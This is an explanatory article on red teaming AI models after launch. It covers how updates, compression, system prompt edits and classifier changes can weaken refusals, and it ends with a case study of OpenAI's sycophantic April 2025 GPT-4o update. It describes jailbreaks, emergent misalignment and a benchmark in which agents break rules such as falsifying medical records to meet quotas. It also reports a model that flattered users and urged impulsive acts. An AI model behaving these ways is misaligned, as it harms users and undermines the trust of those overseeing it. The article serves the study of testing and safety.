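# Red teaming AI models after launch and testing their updates

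## What changes after launch, and what counts as testing again?

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The name comes from American war games, in which a "red" team played the enemy. Computer security adopted it for teams that try to break into a network before real intruders do, and it later spread to AI. With a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, the testers mostly write prompts. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards and obtain answers it should refuse to give, such as instructions for making a weapon.

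Developers do much of their red teaming before launch, and for major releases they report it in a system card, a public account of the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. But models continue to change after launch. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of its launch, each with new training, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) list this as a limit of their method, because a finding from one moment may understate the risk in an updated system or describe a risk that no longer exists. A claim that a developer red teamed a model therefore means little unless it includes the version and date.

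### The parts of a deployed system

The model itself is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training on huge quantities of text produces a base model, and post-training then shapes how it behaves and what it refuses. OpenAI describes post-training as starting with examples of ideal answers and moving on to reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training shifts the weights towards higher-rated responses. Refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does. There is "no firewall" between the weights that carry safety and those that carry capability, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Retraining a model for a friendlier tone could therefore, in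 principle, disrupt a refusal.

The developer also builds other components around the model, including a system prompt and safety classifiers. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. It is ordinary text, so an engineer can change it without any training. Safety classifiers are smaller models that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, in which one classifier checks the input and another scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one) as the model writes it, stopping the answer once the score passes a threshold. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted topics. To cover a new danger, it can extend the list and retrain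 the classifiers without changing the main model.

Tools let the model search the web, run code or edit files. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, also needs software to run those tools and return the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the harness and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Memory stores facts from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads. Neither memory nor looking up a document changes the model's weights. Systems whose weights change as they talk to users are a research prospect, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers them still some way off for the most advanced models.

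The last component is the serving system. A router sends each request to a server and, in some products, chooses which of several models will answer. Sampling code then picks each token from the probabilities the model has computed.

### Kinds of change

Any of these parts can change while the others stay the same. The table's last column is inferred from where each part sits in the system, and nobody has measured it row by row.

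| Change | What it alters | Who can see it | Earlier results in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New post-training under an existing name | The weights, and with them tone, refusals and skills | The developer; customers too, if it publishes a note or a new dated version | Nearly every test of behaviour, including resistance to jailbreaks |
| Point release (an incremental new version, such as a .1) | The weights, often together with prompt and safeguards | Everyone, since the name changes | The same, plus tests of dangerous capabilities |
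| System prompt edit | The instructions that the model reads first | The developer, unless it publishes the text | Tests run through the product; tests of the bare model stand |
| Safety classifier update | Which requests and answers the system blocks | The developer; users notice only the blocks | Jailbreak tests of the whole system, and counts of false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) |
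| New tool or memory feature | What the system can do, and what outside text reaches the model | Users, as a rule | Tests of harmful actions, and of attacks hidden in web pages or files |
| Serving or hardware change, including routing | Which machine or model answers, and how the software picks each token | The developer's engineers, and not always they | In principle anything; above all, whether the tested model and safeguards are the ones at work |

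Even a system prompt edit, seemingly the most harmless of these changes, can make a model perform worse. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, that asked for shorter messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no problems. While users were complaining of worse answers, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the new line on 20 April. It now promises to run a broad suite of tests for every change to that prompt.

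Changes to how a model is served are harder to detect. In August 2025 a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. A separate bug, in software for one type of chip, sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. The model's weights had not changed. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

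Both episodes concerned the quality of answers, and neither shows that refusals weakened. Sharma and colleagues describe a case more relevant to safety. They paid outsiders to attack their classifiers, and one participant seemed to have beaten the system. The classifier had flagged the harmful text correctly, but a fault in the serving code, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed, let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

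Developers also add features to their products quickly. On 16 October 2026, OpenAI gave its service for building agents new skills for making spreadsheets and documents, and a mode that produces tokens faster. Perhaps neither needs red teaming. But CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that testing a model in isolation cannot reveal failures that arise from its interactions with other services, and each new tool adds such interactions. A silent update is a change that the developer doesn't tell users about. OpenAI's failed GPT-4o update of April 2025 was nearly one. The company expected the effect to be subtle and did not proactively announce it, and later admitted that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes.

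### Snapshots and moving names

Businesses and researchers who use a model through its programming interface name the model they want in every request. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version that the customer can keep requesting. Others are aliases, which point to whichever version the developer currently prefers.

Anthropic has used both snapshots and aliases, with names that are easy to confuse. The name claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest snapshot of that model. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* told customers that such aliases usually moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and advised them to use specific versions in finished products. Anthropic then dropped the dates with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model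 IDs and versioning* corrects the "common misconception" that it moves. OpenAI still uses short names as aliases. According to the 9 July 2026 entry in its *Changelog*, requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol.

A jailbreak that worked against an alias in March and fails in June may have been tested on two different models. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated GPT-5 chat model "whose behavior won't change out from under published results".

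Even when a customer uses a fixed snapshot, the system around the model can change. Anthropic commits to not changing the weights behind a model name, but reserves the right to change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and warns that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Classifiers provide a large part of the protection against jailbreaks, so a customer who uses the same snapshot for a year can have quite different protection by the end of it.

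### Why results age when nothing changes

A model that resisted every attack its testers knew at launch may fail months later against a new one, even if the model itself has not changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative holds that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update, but this overlooks changes in what attackers know. A red-team result depends on who did the testing, what they knew and how many hours they had, and CSET accordingly lists a change in the red team's make-up among the reasons for a different outcome. Once somebody publishes a technique, people who could never have devised it can copy it. Ahmad and colleagues see the same danger in red teaming itself if its findings leak.

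The way people use a model also changes after launch. OpenAI said in 2025 that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before, and that this use had not been a primary focus. OpenAI would have learned little about lonely users from tests built around malicious ones.

### Ways of testing, and what each can find

Testers often summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the prohibited output. If 200 attempts yield two prohibited outputs, the rate is 1%. Even a rate this low can leave a model vulnerable to an attacker who tries repeatedly. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to criticize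 a published comparison that allowed one method 392 tries at each request and the other only one. Success rates from before and after a model update also measure different things unless both tests allow the same number of tries per request.

A single successful jailbreak may also matter little, because someone with no training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions. This is why universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a wide range of prohibited requests, are a concern. Sharma and colleagues observe that such a technique in effect turns a model into one without safeguards. They looked for one through a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment to outsiders who find a flaw. They invited 405 people, set ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no one had reported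 a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions even half as fully as an unguarded model would.

A bounty brings in far more ideas for attacks than a company's own staff would have, but participants look for what wins the prize, and if nobody claims it, the reason may only be that capable people didn't take part. The result also applies only to the version tested, here a prototype that refused many more requests than its successors. For a later classifier, light enough for everyday use, the paper's main figures (over 95% of jailbreak attempts refused, against 14% without classifiers) come from automated tests. The bounty and the automated tests both count as testing, but only the bounty had people trying to invent ways past the classifiers. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe a further generation of classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and thank the British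 and American government AI institutes, among others, for red teaming "various versions" of the system.

Automated tests of this sort are fixed evaluations, which consist of a set of inputs and a rule for grading the outputs. They are easy to repeat, so they are the natural way to compare one version with the next, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down. A regression test is a fixed set that a team reruns after each change to see whether anything got worse. Anthropic expects a pass rate near 100% on these, so that any drop is a warning, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends running such a set on a schedule and whenever someone edits an agent's configuration.

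Red teaming supplies material for repeatable tests. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI took prompts that red teamers had written against DALL-E 3, its image generator, and used GPT-4 to produce many more like them, creating a test it could rerun at any time. Such a test will detect an old jailbreak that comes back, but probably not a new one.

Two other methods depend on real users. In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. This shows what typical users prefer, but a few determined attackers barely affect the average, and a harmful answer that pleases the person who asked for it counts as a success. Monitoring live traffic can catch attackers using methods that no tester foresaw, but only after they have started. Live traffic also comes without correct answers to check the model's responses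 against, and Anthropic found in 2025 that its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to trace a fault.

Fresh red teaming is the way to find weaknesses that nobody has listed, though CSET stresses that it can never prove a model has none. Before launch, testers may face a model with some of its safeguards missing. Only the live product has all of them, including the enforcement of usage policies, and by then, as Ahmad and colleagues note, users have it as well. Red teaming is also expensive, and developers use it selectively. In May 2025 OpenAI described it as a step for frontier models (the most capable ones) and for those that open up risky new kinds of product. Its general list of checks consisted of fixed evaluations, hands-on trials by its own staff and A/B tests. On that description, an update in neither category could go through all the general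 checks and reach every user without anyone having tried to find a new way to break it.

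## Can a small update undo tested safety?

Skipping fresh red teaming for an update matters more if such changes can weaken refusals that held before. Researchers study this by running the same tests on a model before and after changing one thing. Most use open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Many change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples.

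### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless examples can also make a model less safe. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, making one pass through each. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

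After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. After training on Dolly, the rates rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2. The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training. Safety consistently worsened more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%.

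These experiments imitate a customer adapting a model, but a developer retraining its own model would normally include much more safety training. Both models tested are also old now. The experiments show that training on data with no harmful content can weaken refusals, but they don't measure how often developers' own updates do so.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to all sorts of questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples from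 one field at a time and tested it on 44 prompts, most of them on other subjects. Wrong advice caused broad misalignment in every field, while correct advice did not. One model trained to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. This could more easily happen by accident, since a developer could deploy a faulty grader without noticing. It took only 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

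The change can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. But models vary greatly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous content. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

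Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A model that went from 10% to 55% would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen's unusual architecture may have limited how much the training method could change it. Each combination had only one training run.

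For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models scored near zero. That is more reassuring than the Alpaca and Dolly results, although the models are newer and the training was gentler. However, researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with a short list of questions, and on the standard eight, models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on average. The longer test showed that the same models had become more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18, which a developer who reran only the short test would have missed.

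### Compressed copies

Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. For example, 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 values. People who compress models tend to check that the model is still capable but assume that it still refuses the same requests.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether quantized models that keep their text quality also keep their safety. The tests covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Eleven combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In seven of those, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved. Formats that kept five bits or more per weight changed the refusal rate by less than three points.

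Compression can also make a model more cautious. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts before compression and 34.8% after. It also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at spotting harm. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe on a different test, in which the reply to each of 562 harmful requests already had a compliant opening. It continued the reply harmfully in 18.0% of cases before compression and 24.2% after. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either test.

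Kaya then altered the weights by the same amount in random patterns. On average these alterations had almost no effect, whereas reversing the real rounding error reversed its effect on behaviour. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on refusals. Results on single prompts are also noisy. Even 8-bit copies, which are nearly identical to the originals, got a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. One prompt that starts to work after an update is weak evidence that the model has become less safe overall.

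These are small models, and the results don't directly show how the large developers compress theirs. Serving a model can carry a related risk. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes sharp losses of safety in some models when the operator compresses the stored record of the conversation so far, but not the weights. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal these losses.

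### Edited instructions

A system prompt edit can make a model refuse more harmful requests in two ways. The model may get better at telling them from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones, and let z convert a share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

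- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], where a lower value means a greater readiness to refuse

Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. If an edit raises refusals of unsafe requests to 95% without improving d′, a measure of how well the model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, the model will also refuse about 18% of safe requests.

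The researchers tried eight types of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, on 13 models. In all 13, prompts that stressed refusing lowered c compared with prompts that stressed answering. Across all requests, models refused 20.8% of the time under prompts that stressed refusing and 15.5% under the other types. The type of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of that in d′. Clearer wording also made models more willing to refuse, but didn't reliably make them better at judging which requests to refuse.

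The evidence on current commercial models is limited, because this part of the study tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. A small model graded the answers, and one human rater who checked 105 of them agreed with the final labels 69% of the time.

Other experiments also show that a prompt alone can change refusals. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a new system prompt cut a Qwen3.5 model's compliance with one class of persuasive harmful requests from 59.3% to 46.2%. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety reminder made three models safer but had mixed effects on how they handled harmless requests. A safety edit therefore also needs a test for false positives.

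### Successive commercial versions

Laboratory experiments isolate one change, but a commercial release usually combines many. The most direct comparison is in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which now includes models from 2026. The benchmark put agents in 40 simulated jobs where breaking a rule was the easy way to meet a target. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial had a quota of 50 but only 30 eligible patients, and could edit the medical records. Each job came in two wordings, and a panel of AI models judged whether the agent had intentionally broken the rules.

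| Product line | Versions | Older: runs with violations | Newer: runs with violations | Change clearly beyond sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | Yes |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | Yes |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | No |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | No |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | No |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | No |
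| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | No |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | No |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | No |

Five model lines improved and four got worse, but only the regressions in Grok and GPT were larger than expected by chance. In GLM, MiniMax and Gemini, however, the average severity of violations fell by more than expected by chance.

Results for coding agents are more favourable. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared model versions on the same combinations of task and harness, running each combination four times. Out of 719 combinations, 227 compromised Claude Opus 4.6 at least once but never Opus 4.8, and only seven did the reverse. For Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, the counts were 310 and five out of 812. GPT-5.6 Sol was a smaller improvement over GPT-5.5. In the 465 combinations that compromised both, the share of compromised runs fell from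 93.6% to 89.0%. These results don't contradict the GPT regression in the table, since the versions and the kind of failure are different.

Models have tended to become safer over time, with interruptions. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), newer models among the 72 tested tended to commit fewer violations (a rank correlation of −0.61). *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search for attacks on Google's open Gemma models. The search's average success rate was 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. The paper ran only three searches per model, so the rise and fall are suggestive but not statistically established. The next version of a model will often be at least as safe as the current one, but customers have no guarantee of this.

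### Why safety regresses

One explanation is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. A model that starts with a refusal usually continues with one, so a small change in the probabilities of those words can alter the whole reply. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), an untuned model's rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.2% to 42.4% depending on a tiny difference in the opening. Kaya's Llama result fits this explanation, because the model's extra caution disappeared when the test supplied the opening. Kadadekar found that compressed models with larger refusal losses also began their refusals in more varied ways.

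This is good evidence that openings matter, but a developer can't use it to predict which update will cause trouble. Earlier research had traced refusals to a direction in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. Kadadekar found that direction almost intact even in copies that had lost most of their refusals, and Kaya found shifts along it in copies whose behaviour had not changed.

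New training may also overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Qi and colleagues proposed this as one explanation for their results with harmless datasets, and a possible conflict between being helpful and being harmless as another. They did not test either explanation, and the partial recovery after they added refusal examples fits both.

For emergent misalignment, there is stronger evidence of a different process, in which training strengthens something already present in the model. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity that corresponds to a toxic character. Turning it up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four open models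 and linked the features to stories about villains in the original training text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of such directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking a random set of the same size left them at 27.5%. This is close to a proper causal test, but Domingues and colleagues regard the explanation as unsettled because supporters of rival accounts have used different models and data. The evidence also doesn't establish that the same process explains ordinary losses of refusal.

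Finally, changes that are each safe alone may be harmful in combination. OpenAI suspects this happened with the reward changes in its failed GPT-4o update, but none of the training experiments above tested it. The closest evidence is from Gupta and Tanwisuth, who found that the effect of clearer wording depended on the type of system prompt. A full test would need a version of the model for every combination of changes, so five changes would require 32 versions. This may be why this explanation is the least tested.

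### How many tests are enough?

A model can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A model that passes all 1,000 tests could still fail up to about 3,000 times in a million similar requests.

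Detecting a small deterioration takes many more tests. To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of prompts per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, n is about 23,500. For a jump like GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5% to 31.8%, about 30 prompts are enough. A small regression test can therefore catch a large drop in refusals but will usually miss a doubling in the rate of a rare failure.

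Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If every prompt that broke the old version also broke the new one, about 8,000 prompts would be enough to detect that doubling. The reduction gets smaller as more verdicts flip at random, as they did for Kaya.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent and drawn at random from the requests that matter. Li and colleagues found no violations in 80 runs of Claude Opus 4.7, but they counted only 40 cases because the runs were two wordings of each of 40 jobs. Their upper bound on the violation rate, using a slightly stricter convention, was 8.8%. Treating all 80 runs as independent would have lowered it to 4.5%.

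Red-team attempts depart much further from these assumptions. Testers choose the attacks they think most likely to work, learn from each failed attack and copy whatever succeeds. A thousand attempts may consist of ten ideas with a hundred variations each. If the outcomes within each idea have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction for clustered samples reduces the thousand to about 20 independent tests. If no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is then about 14% instead of 0.3%, and it applies only to ideas similar to those the testers tried.

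Testing a new version with attacks that beat the old one tends to make the new version look safer, because those attacks were selected for succeeding against the old version. In the Gemma study, attacks found against one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Replaying attacks found against Gemma 2 on Gemma 3 would have produced few successes, even though a fresh search succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against any other generation reported here.

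## Why did tests miss the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it tended to give users pleasing answers rather than honest or sensible ones. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This happened in ordinary conversations, without a jailbreak. OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks and judged the results good enough to launch.

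OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on Friday that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", though OpenAI later wrote that it had not proactively announced the update. The company published no new benchmark scores, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation.

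OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The prompt edit could only be a stopgap because, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains, system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

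In its account of the failure, OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o, and the April 2025 update was probably the sixth. The company didn't say which five it meant, but its *Model Release Notes* list updates in August, September and November 2024 and in January and March 2025. In the August entry, OpenAI admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the model's responses had changed, and called measuring such changes an open research problem. Eight months later, it still had no release test for sycophancy.

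### How the training changed

OpenAI had separately prepared several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually marks a bad answer, but people can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

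OpenAI has not published the weights of these signals, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose training scores each answer by a weighted average of the primary signal and user approval. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
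| 20% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.78 |

If two changes each add ten percentage points to the weight on user approval, either one alone shrinks the honest answer's lead from 0.08 to 0.02, but both together make training reward flattery. A team that tested the changes separately could easily approve each of them, although it might notice the smaller lead.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Testing the changes separately also can't fully explain the failure, because OpenAI evaluated the combined model before releasing it.

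### What each check reported

None of OpenAI's deployment tests tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company's fixed evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

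OpenAI's experts then talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". They did not identify sycophancy as a problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on malicious users trying to cause direct harm. They also included questions about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination (stating made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. It did not publish this update's safety results or report any red teaming of the update, which it reserved for frontier models and risky new kinds of product.

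Finally, the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a poor independent check, because the new reward had trained the model to earn that kind of approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to look better without giving better answers.

OpenAI had favourable metrics, but a few testers had doubts they could not quantify. It launched the update and a week later called that the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers' impressions. In hindsight he is right about this update. However, OpenAI has not said how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they often do, blocking every such launch would also stop many harmless updates, and it would be better to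 respond to a vague doubt by running another test than by cancelling the release.

### Would red teaming have caught it?

A red team looking for jailbreaks would probably have missed the problem, because a sycophantic model can still refuse to help with a weapon while telling a user that a reckless plan is brilliant.

OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5 show that a model can resist jailbreaks well and still respond badly to vulnerable users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the 3 October update. When OpenAI replayed known jailbreaks, the August version avoided prohibited content in 92.6% to 96.7% of cases, depending on the subject. It did so in only 27.3% of cases on a new test of conversations in which users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and in 50.7% on another new test, for unhealthy emotional dependence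 on ChatGPT. The October version scored 92.6% and 97.6% on the two new tests.

OpenAI built the new tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the August scores don't represent ordinary use and probably exaggerate the improvement. Even so, the August version reached users with these weaknesses more than three months after the GPT-4o rollback. The new tests didn't exist when it launched, so OpenAI could only run them on it afterward.

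Red teaming can also cover users who mean no harm. OpenAI's May 2025 description of it included searching for new risks, and a tester could have played someone with a growing delusion or a plan to quit their job on impulse. This might well have produced alarming examples. But to show that the update was worse than the version it replaced, testers would have had to hold comparable conversations with both. A red team would also have needed the power to stop the launch, since OpenAI overruled the testers who did have doubts.

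The most useful addition would probably have been a sycophancy test on the old and new versions, with a limit on how much worse the new one could be. Red teamers could have supplied realistic conversations for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a similar test for related problems with mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The test is a form of automated red teaming that looks for harm to the user. Realistic but adversarial simulated users held long conversations with the model, adapting to what it said, and OpenAI graded every reply from the model.

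### Allegations about GPT-4o's original testing

Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that it rushed safety testing before GPT-4o's original launch in 2024. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that Altman brought the launch forward to compete with Google and thereby "made proper safety testing impossible", as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company compressed months of safety testing into one week. Raine died on 11 April 2025, according to Carrier Management (2025), two weeks before the sycophantic update.

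The Raine complaint also claims that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. The complaint bases this on the GPT-5 system card, where OpenAI contrasted newer tests that use multi-turn conversations with its standard set. That contrast gives the claim some support, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI never tested GPT-4o in longer conversations. If the claim is true, this gap in testing would also matter for sycophancy, because a model can reinforce a false belief gradually over many replies.

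### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to run an opt-in alpha test in some cases, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores in August 2025, in the GPT-5 system card. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The A/B result is more convincing because OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward in training GPT-5. If it used a similar grader for the fixed test, some of the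 improvement on that test may reflect the grader's preferences. OpenAI gave no score for the withdrawn April version of GPT-4o.

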